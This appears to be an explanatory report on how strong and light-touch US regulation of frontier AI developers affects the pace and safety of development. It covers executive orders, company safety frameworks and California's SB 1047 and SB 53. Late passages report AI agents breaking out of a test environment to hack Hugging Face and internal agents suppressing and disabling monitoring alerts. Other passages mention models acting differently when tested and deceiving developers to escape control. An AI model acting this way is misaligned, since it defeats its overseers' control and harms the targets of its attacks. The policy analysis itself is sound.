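# How strong and light-touch US regulation of AI companies affects the pace and safety of AI development

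## What strong and light-touch regulation mean, and how their effects can be measured

Regulation of frontier AI in the United States consists of laws, executive orders and company promises. It covers frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Congress has not passed a law that sets safety duties for their most capable models. Federal policy relies mainly on voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no regulator can directly enforce, while California and New York have enacted binding disclosure and reporting requirements.

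Light-touch regulation means relying on voluntary commitments, existing law and, at most, duties to disclose. Strong regulation means legal duties backed by outside checks, penalties and a power to stop a model's training, use or release. President Donald Trump argued for a light touch in a December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which says that the country is in a race with its adversaries and that to win it, American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". Nat Purser, whose research institute wants mandatory audits for all frontier developers, told AP that oversight gets harder as the models grow more powerful (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). The two positions rest on two factual claims, that rules would slow development and that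 rules would make it safer. Both could be true, and how far either is true depends on the rule.

### The range of instruments

Governments can choose among roughly eight instruments. The table lists them from weakest to strongest and describes the usual design of each, though actual statutes combine them.

| Instrument | Who decides | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | The developer | The developer, or outsiders it invites | Bad publicity |
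| Disclosure duty | A legislature or agency lists what developers must publish or report | A regulator, and the public where it can read the text | A fine for silence or falsehood, but not for an unsafe model |
| Incident reporting | A legislature or agency defines an incident and sets a deadline | The developer detects; a regulator receives the report | A fine for a late or missing report |
| External audit | A legislature or agency sets the scope | An outside auditor, often one the developer pays | A penalty for refusing the audit, sometimes for failing it |
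| Liability | A court, after the harm | The injured party's lawyers | Damages |
| Pre-release review | A government agency | Government testers | No release, if the agency can block; otherwise nothing |
| Licensing | An agency that grants or refuses permission | The same agency | Loss of the licence, fines or prosecution |
| Ban | A legislature | An agency or prosecutors | Fines, court orders or prison |

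The ranking is rough, because a court that awards very large damages may deter a company more than an agency that grants licences as a formality. Liability can also belong to either regime. The ordinary law of negligence already exists, so it is part of a light-touch regime, while a new statute written for AI harms would be part of a strong one. A developer that makes a voluntary commitment also runs some legal risk if it advertises a safeguard it lacks, because, according to the National Law Review, the Federal Trade Commission already applies consumer protection law to companies' claims about the safety of their AI.

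The larger difference in strength is between laws that only require developers to disclose information and laws that also require independent verification. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compared the California and New York laws and found that both set deadlines for reporting incidents (15 days in California, 72 hours in New York) but neither requires independent verification. Under such laws, the regulator learns what the developer has noticed and chosen to classify as an incident. An audit requirement is meant to reveal what the developer missed or left out, though auditors see only what their terms of access allow.

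*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists many of the bills now before Congress that would impose stronger regulation. The FRONTIER Act combines incident reports and audits with an emergency power for the Secretary of Commerce to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Two other bills would make developers liable for hacking by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would bar the release of superintelligent systems and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists.

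### Federal policy from 2023 to December 2026

Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models" (Section 4.2; Federal Register, 2023). These are broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The companies had to report their training plans, their protection of the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. It also covered any computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A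 cluster of that capacity would need at least eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center, a think tank, describes as a Cold War-era law for ensuring the nation's defence. The act lets the president collect information for studies of the industrial base. Commerce reasoned in the Federal Register notice *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) that arms makers and cybersecurity firms were already building AI into their products, so the government needed to know whether the models were reliable and well protected. This argument supports a duty to report, and Section 4.2 gave Commerce no power to halt a training run or a release.

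The Commerce Department sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 and in September proposed to replace it with quarterly reports, covering the past quarter and plans for the next six months. The proposal had not been finalized as of that November, according to its entry in AGORA (2024), a database of AI policy documents. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, so the federal reporting duty lasted less than fifteen months. Three days later he signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which told agencies to identify their actions under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that hindered American AI dominance.

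The administration then sought preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The December 2025 order instead set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funds from states whose laws the administration found onerous. In February 2026 the White House wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader that a frontier AI bill there was "unfixable", and the bill died, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A legislative framework followed in March, but like the order and the letter, it was not a statute.

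In May 2026 the Trump administration considered making frontier developers obtain government clearance before release, after Anthropic previewed Mythos, a model whose skill at finding software vulnerabilities alarmed officials. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines. The order that Trump signed on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, was much milder. According to Defense One (2026), it invites developers to give the government 30 days of access before release, down from 90 in an earlier outline, and forbids agencies to impose licensing or preclearance. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service report, identifies a weakness in the order, which is that a major developer can decline to give access. In September the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary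 accord with Trump on internal controls and outside auditors.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterms, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). When they take control in January 2027, they will be short of the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate and well short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto by President Trump. Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back. Two days after the results, the Justice Department announced a task force whose tasks include advising on proposals that promote AI "without burdensome regulation", according to the memorandum quoted in the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. As of early December, AP found no consensus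 in Congress on which ideas could reach a final bill, or on whether federal law should displace state law.

### Release delay and development delay

A release delay is the time by which a rule postpones customers' access to a model, and a development delay is the time by which it postpones the creation of a given capability. Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 March and a government review keeps it from customers until 31 March. The release delay is thirty days. If the company's researchers have been using the model since 1 March, work on its successor goes on as before, and the development delay may be close to zero.

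How much the two differ depends on internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model inside the company before or without public release. Kwon and Casper write that companies use their strongest models internally to write code, analyse experiments and build the next models faster. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on Claude's "very active role in designing the next Claude". A rule that applies only at public release does not restrict this internal use.

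The effect on the pace of development also depends on whether delays add up. If a rule makes only customers wait, the public stays thirty days behind the laboratory, and the gap does not grow from one generation of models to the next. If the rule also keeps researchers from using each new model until its review ends, and they need that model to build the next one, developing four generations could take up to 120 days longer. Most proposals fall between these two cases, because delaying release also affects research. Revenue and user feedback arrive later, and engineers spend time on the review. But computing power that would have served customers is free for research in the meantime, so a release delay could in principle speed development up a little.

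The same distinction also determines which safety risks a rule can reduce. A pre-release review can keep criminals from obtaining a dangerous model, but it does little to prevent harm from a model used inside the company. There, as Kwon and Casper describe, staff often use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and a model may have permission to change code or launch training runs. The California and New York laws address internal use but leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined. Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from 2025, enforcement would begin only when a model is deployed outside the company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, notes that experts have called the practice a potential legal loophole and that outsiders know little about how companies carry it out. A strict release rule might increase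 use of the loophole by giving companies another reason not to release their best models.

### Measures of pace

Release dates are public and easy to count, and they are the natural measure of release delay. They are a poor measure of development delay because companies time releases around rivals, computing capacity and their own safety concerns, and may use a model internally for months before launching it.

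The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. Differences in score can be roughly converted into time. If the best score rises by 12 points a year, a new frontier model that scores 2 points below the trend is about two months behind it. But the index mostly covers released models, because it relies on models that outsiders can test. A single score also hides differences between a model's skills, and developers can train models to do well on the tests used to calculate it.

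Task horizons measure something closer to what people worry about. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a task can be before a model's success rate drops to a given level, usually one half. A task's length is the time a skilled human would need to do it. The tasks are mostly in software, where success is easy to score. Long tasks are also expensive to design and to time with human workers, so the estimates are least certain for the strongest models, which are the ones a regulator would care about.

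None of these measures directly shows the capabilities of the most advanced models companies have internally. To learn about those, outsiders depend on the companies' own statements or on a reporting requirement like the one that lapsed in 2025.

### Measures of safety

Incidents are the most direct evidence, and some have already occurred, including unauthorized cyberattacks by frontier models. But the number of known incidents rises when more people use AI agents, when companies look harder and when a law requires companies to report them, so a good reporting law will at first make the record look worse. The harms that most concern supporters of strong regulation are also rare or have never happened, so a clean record is very weak evidence about their risk. Ten years without a catastrophe would still be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a constant yearly probability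 of about 26 per cent, because 0.74^10 is about 0.05.

Tests can find dangerous abilities before they do harm. They can show that a model is able to do something, but if the model fails, it may only be because the testers didn't ask in the right way or because the model behaved differently when tested. Test results also go out of date quickly. Kwon and Casper point out that companies can keep modifying internal systems without any fixed release, so a result may describe a system that has since changed.

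The remaining measure is whether someone outside the company has verified its safeguards. An auditor can establish whether access to the weights is restricted, whether monitoring runs on internal agents, and whether the company follows its own safety framework, the written policy on which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do about them. Regulation can probably improve this measure faster than the others. However, it measures effort, and a safeguard that works as designed can still fail against a model its designers did not foresee. There is also little record of such verification so far. The signatories of the September accord agreed only in December to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

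### The counterfactual problem

The effect of a rule is the difference between what happened with it in force and what would have happened without it. Even perfect measures would capture only what happened, because nobody can observe the alternative.

Researchers in medicine or labour economics can measure a policy's effect by comparing many similar people or firms, some affected by it and some not. But only about half a dozen American companies develop frontier AI, and each makes a few major releases a year at irregular intervals, so a rule that delayed every release by thirty days would be hard to tell from ordinary variation. There is also no good control group. A law in California or New York reaches all the leading American companies, because they all do business there, and Chinese developers differ in their access to chips and in much else.

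The timing of rules also makes their effects harder to measure. The 2026 review order, for example, came weeks after Mythos had alarmed Washington. If governments write rules when capabilities jump, a simple before-and-after comparison will tend to find faster progress and more incidents after each rule, even if the rule slowed progress and prevented some incidents. A company may also adopt a safeguard voluntarily to head off a law, and that safeguard then counts in favour of self-regulation even though the threat of regulation produced it. Biden's order is a weak test case because it imposed only a reporting duty and ended before Commerce had settled the permanent form of the reports.

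Analysts therefore fill the gap with assumptions, and their results can look more reliable than they are. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure that Broadband Breakfast notes is based on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate also concerns how fast businesses adopt AI, not how fast developers build more capable models.

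Better evidence comes from cases in which a restriction with a known start date applied to one developer but not its rivals. One such case occurred in June 2026, when the administration made Anthropic suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities while other companies kept selling theirs. This is a single, unusual case, but it allows a comparison between Anthropic and developers that were not restricted.

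## The 2023 White House commitments and the companies' own safety frameworks

Voluntary commitments have been in place longer than any binding US rule on frontier AI, so they have a longer record to judge. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. All of them said they would keep to the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that the July text covered only models more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company behind the frontier therefore had to do very little under it. The September text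 covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best.

Sixteen companies initially signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) counts twenty signatories in all. Each company promised to publish a safety framework and to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The White House commitments contain nothing comparable. A company that kept this promise might have to delay development indefinitely.

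The model for the frameworks was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which it developed with METR and published in September 2023. The policy consisted of if-then commitments: if a model shows a certain dangerous capability, the company must have certain safeguards in place before going further. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The third level, ASL-3, mainly guarded against people with modest resources and expertise using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. It called for filters that block requests for help with such weapons and for better protection of the model weights. Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined and expected to fill in the details as models improved.

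OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published such a policy. But Zhang and colleagues report that eight of the twenty Seoul signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had not.

### The 2025 compliance study

Wang and colleagues measured whether the sixteen companies had kept their White House commitments. The text never defined what would count as, for example, "protecting children", so they split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original. A company earned a point only if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

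Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. A quarter is a lot of disagreement for yes-or-no questions, and the team blames it largely on how vague the commitments are.

The average score was 53 per cent, or 16 of the 30 indicators. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77), Microsoft (73), and Amazon and Meta (67 each). IBM scored 53, Nvidia and Salesforce 50, and Cohere 43. Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI all scored 37, and Apple, the last to sign, scored 13. The top six companies are the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74 per cent, against 41 for the other ten. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, against 45 for those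 that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the commitments suited the first group's business practices better.

The spread between commitments was even wider than the spread between companies.

| What the companies promised | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them | 4 | 92% |
| Report models' capabilities, limits and safety tests publicly | 7 | 64% |
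| Research societal risks, including bias and threats to privacy | 4 | 55% |
| Share information on risks with other companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Have insiders and outsiders test models for dangerous behaviour | 3 | 35% |
| Help to meet society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 2 | 34% |
| Protect unreleased model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

The score for weight security is 17 per cent in the paper's abstract and 23 per cent in its results. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which has zero in one version and full marks in the other. The high score at the top of the table is also misleading, because companies that make no audio or image models automatically received full marks. Anthropic received four of its 24 points this way. Among the eight companies that make such models, the average was 84 per cent.

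Weight security matters a great deal for safety because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without any of the developer's safeguards. But a low score for it is hard to interpret, because companies have good reason to keep their security arrangements secret. The low score for rewarding outside reports is harder to excuse, since a company that wants outsiders to report flaws in its models has to tell them that it will pay.

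Wang and colleagues counted only public evidence, which probably lowered the scores, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. They also raised the scores by giving credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that undermined it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The companies' actual compliance could therefore be higher or lower than the average score of 53 per cent.

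The scores also don't measure how much the commitments changed what companies do. All sixteen companies describe their models' capabilities, but they would do that anyway to sell them. The White House created no mechanism to monitor the signatories. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require companies to report what they changed as a result.

### Independent grading in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is the newest grading and covers safety practice in general. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed overall. On a scale where an A is worth 4, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The best grade for safety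 frameworks was a B-. The best grade for existential safety, meaning plans to keep control of far more capable systems, was a D+, and six companies failed in that category.

The reviewers' more specific criticisms concern who can stop a release. At OpenAI, leadership can override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews safeguards. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear whether any body can halt a release without executives' agreement. xAI has published thresholds but has no procedure linking a breach to its release decisions.

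These grades depend heavily on the graders. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share that concern. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, which may partly explain their grades. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises developers of open-weight models, whose customers can add their own controls. The order of the leading companies is probably more reliable than the grades, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also took the first three places in the 2025 study, although both exercises favour companies that publish a lot.

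The index is also poor evidence on whether binding law improves safety. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud ranked above xAI although neither had published a safety framework, and the reviewers attribute the two Chinese companies' grades largely to Chinese regulation. But DeepSeek failed under the same regulation, and Mistral ranked last despite the European Union's rules.

### How the companies revised their frameworks

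On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0 and dropped the pledge to pause. The original policy, as PC Gamer quotes it, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fall behind. Williams and Freund compare the two versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, a research institute. Anthropic still commits to keeping its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do. It has moved more demanding measures, such as security strong enough to stop a state from stealing the weights, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It will adopt stronger measures if other companies do, or if it has a clear lead.

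The new version also raises the threshold for AI that does AI research, which matters for internal deployment. Under the old policy, if a model could fully replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The threshold is now a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

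In return, Anthropic promises more disclosure. It will publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones it thinks pose significant additional risk. It will also publish a list of safety goals and grade its own progress, though it does not treat the goals as hard commitments. Williams and Freund welcome both, especially the reports on internal models. They add that Anthropic still sets its own goals and decides what to redact, and that the reports need outside review only in narrow circumstances.

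Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for the change:

- Its tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Models now pass most of the quick biology tests, which rules out a strong case that the risk is low. But this does not prove that the risk is high, and by the time slower laboratory studies end, more powerful models are available.
- Washington had turned towards competitiveness and growth, so the government action that Anthropic had hoped its thresholds would prompt did not come.
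- A single company may be unable to meet the highest requirements. A RAND report that Anthropic cites calls its top standard of weight security "currently not possible".

Williams and Freund identify competition as the main justification. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, less responsible developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund also mention that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a threshold had been reached, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

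People disagree about how firm the old pledge was. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, wrote in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic had always been able to revise its key commitments in this way. He accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter on the forum LessWrong replied that Anthropic employees had told him "on more than a dozen occasions" that the policy was binding. Disagreement about what a company promised weakens the effect of bad publicity, which is the main penalty for breaking a pledge.

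OpenAI had added an exception for competition ten months earlier, in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. The framework sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. If a rival releases a model above either threshold without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, provided it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledges the change, and stays more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this exception and to OpenAI's decision to stop requiring tests for persuasion and disinformation.

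The conditions are weaker than they look. Once criminals can use one poorly protected model, a second adds less to the overall risk, so the first condition becomes easier to meet as standards fall. If five companies use this reasoning in turn, each may add little risk while the total becomes large. The third condition sets a minimum only slightly above the safeguards of the rival that triggered the exception. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, and some of the four companies cite competitors as a reason.

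### Erosion, or preparation for law

Critics of self-regulation see a pattern in this history of companies keeping easy pledges and dropping those that would slow them down. Anthropic's revision fits the pattern well. The company kept ASL-3, which it had introduced in May 2025 at what it calls reasonable cost, and dropped its pledge to pause before it had ever had to carry out a pause. The difficulty of testing does not explain this by itself, because when Anthropic could not tell whether a model had crossed the ASL-3 threshold, it applied the safeguards as a precaution, and it could have kept that rule for higher levels. The justification for dropping the pause is the argument about rivals, which is about speed.

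The White House scores support this reading less clearly. Some neglected promises, such as weight security, are expensive, but a reward scheme for outside reports is cheap. So is writing a safety framework, which eight Seoul signatories failed to do. Cost therefore cannot fully explain those failures, and the lack of anyone to enforce the promises may matter as much.

One pledge also seems to have held even though it delayed development. In August 2026 OpenAI found that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold, and it announced a two-week pause in part of its training. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing at that point, and that the company had never before paused development over safety. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research"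 from its new security standards. This is only moderate evidence that pledges change what companies do, because OpenAI had other strong reasons to stop, including its agents' attack on another company's systems a month earlier.

Dropping the pledge may have changed what Anthropic says more than what it is likely to do. Williams and Freund already thought the company was unlikely to pause, and they prefer an open change to a promise it would not keep. They think the real loss is the public scrutiny, and perhaps regulation, that breaking the old pledge would have attracted but a report admitting to high risk will not. METR's policy director, whom Zhang and colleagues quote, worried about a "frog-boiling effect", in which risk rises gradually and no single step prompts anyone to stop.

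Supporters of a light touch can answer that commitments let companies try out safeguards before anyone knows enough to write them into law. Despite their criticisms, Wang and colleagues grant that voluntary measures allow companies to test different approaches and pursue goals other than minimising legal risk. Anthropic revised its policy four times in 29 months. In the last revision it added the risk that a model might sabotage the training of its successors, and removed nuclear and radiological risks. If a statute had fixed the 2023 thresholds, regulators would have had to enforce limits that, by Anthropic's account, even the developer could not reliably measure. This is a serious argument against writing detailed capability thresholds into legislation. It is a weaker argument against requiring companies to admit auditors or report incidents, because those duties do not depend on such measurements.

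Later laws borrowed from the companies' frameworks. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and the European Union's code of practice asks for similar documents. Williams and Freund describe the company policies as a foundation for all three. OpenAI has since tried to turn another of its practices into law. After extending its own monitoring during training, it asked California to require such monitoring, according to OpenAI's *Pacing our model development*.

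Laws also influence company practice. The Future of Life Institute observed that five companies published or expanded their frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from its Preparedness Framework, draws on METR's original proposal and frontier safety laws.

The state laws adopted the duty to have a framework but let companies choose their own thresholds and safeguards, and they left out the Seoul promise to stop. Anthropic addresses its legal duties in a separate compliance document, so it could drop its pause pledge less than eight weeks after California's law took effect. The second reading is right about the companies' procedures, which have become law, but the first is right about the pledge most likely to slow development, which Anthropic abandoned and no American legislature has enacted. Anthropic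 could easily revise its framework, which allowed it to improve its list of risks but also to remove the pause pledge.

If competition prevents companies from keeping such a pledge alone, a rule that bound all of them would remove that obstacle. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic, by its own logic, should push harder for strong regulation. Karnofsky answers that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely".

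## California's vetoed safety bill and the state laws that followed

In 2024 California nearly enacted a duty to hold back dangerous models, a version of what the companies had promised at Seoul. In late August its legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, known as SB 1047, by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. On 29 September 2025 he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The differences between the two bills show fairly well what supporters of strong regulation had to give up to get a law.

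### The two bills clause by clause

The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version it sent to Newsom, with its *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 training operations, costing over $100 million | More than 10^26 operations; most duties only for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
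| Safety duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm; no release if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Shutdown | Be able to stop training and every copy the developer controls | None |
| Audit | Every year, by an outside auditor | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees generally, and contractors and unpaid advisers who work on risk | Employees responsible for critical safety risks |
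| Penalty | Up to 10% of the model's training compute cost, then up to 30%; also damages and injunctions | Up to $1 million per violation |

Reasonable care, the standard in ordinary negligence law, requires a company to do what a careful company in its position would do. SB 1047 would have let a court consider how good the developer's safety protocol was, whether the developer followed it, and how it compared with those of rivals with similar models. None of these factors would have been conclusive, so a developer could have matched the industry's usual practice and still lost in court. "Critical harm" meant mass casualties from weapons of mass destruction, at least $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks or crimes by a model, or harm of comparable severity.

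SB 53 contains no such standard. A large developer must publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, outside evaluators and the security of model weights. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier version of the bill called this a "light-touch approach" and noted that the bill prescribed no particular standards. The developer must follow its framework or face a fine. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives company lawyers a reason to keep them vague, because precise promises are easier to break. A developer may also weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days.

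The clauses on internal deployment matter most for the pace of development. SB 1047 would have required a developer to assess a model before using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, and its ban on unreasonable risk would have covered that use as well as release. A company that found such a risk could not have used the model to write code for its successor. SB 53 allows this unless the company's own framework forbids it. The company only has to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

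Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 also narrowed eligibility for its whistleblower protections. The new protections cover only an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", so an engineer who comes across a danger while working on something else has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. In an earlier article, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025), Winshell attributed the law's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

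SB 1047's maximum fine rose with the cost of the computing power used to train a model. For a first violation, it was $10 million for a model at the bill's $100 million minimum and $100 million for a model trained with $1 billion of compute. The maximum tripled for repeat violations. The attorney general could seek these fines only if a violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety, but could seek an injunction over any violation. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million, which is at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company the law defines as a large developer, and its penalty clause does not provide for injunctions.

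Even so, SB 1047 was not a licensing law, because the final bill would not have required an official to approve a model before its release. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of an early draft, described a new state entity that would oversee the development of powerful models. In the final bill, a nine-member board would have approved regulations, such as updates to the compute threshold.

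### The predictions and the veto

OpenAI warned Wiener in August 2024 that SB 1047 would slow innovation and push engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that companies could not avoid the bill by moving, because it applied to any company doing business in the state. Meta, which let anyone download its Llama models, argued that the bill would discourage open releases. After amendments that it had requested, Anthropic wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though it was not certain.

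The bill's text gave the most support to the prediction about open models. The original developer had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor the model's "derivatives", which included copies and lightly modified versions, caused critical harm. A company that has published its weights cannot add a safeguard later or take the model back. Another company that modified the model using at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have become a developer with its own duties. Critics also feared the shutdown clause, but they had less reason to, because it covered only copies under the developer's control.

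In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and for applying strict standards even to a large model's most basic functions.

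The objection about size is partly right, because a threshold based on training compute will miss a small model trained on dangerous biological data. But SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, has the same gap. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and exempts smaller companies from most of its duties. His stated reasoning therefore does not explain well why he vetoed one bill and signed the other. The burden on companies explains the difference better, and Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to the technology industry's objections.

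Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report warned that AI could cause "irreversible harms" without safeguards, according to Semafor's *California governor Gavin Newsom seeks AI guardrails* (2025). SB 53 cites the group's principles and builds on its preference for transparency.

### SB 53's first year

The most visible result has been more documentation, including the five new or expanded safety frameworks that the Future of Life Institute noted. It is hard to say how much of this California caused, because European deadlines were also approaching and, according to the text of SB 53, the major developers already published such documents voluntarily.

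The public cannot yet know how many incidents companies have reported, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law and the first anonymised summary is not due until January 2027. The count may turn out low even if companies obey the law, because SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Three of the four categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

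The attack of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, shows how much depends on the definition. Because the attack killed and injured nobody and began during an evaluation, OpenAI could argue that SB 53 did not require a report. SB 1047 would have required one within 72 hours if a model had acted "other than at the request of a user" in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. SB 53's definition better fits a later discovery. OpenAI reported in October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

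Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". Only the attorney general can bring such a claim to court, and OpenAI does not appear to have been fined.

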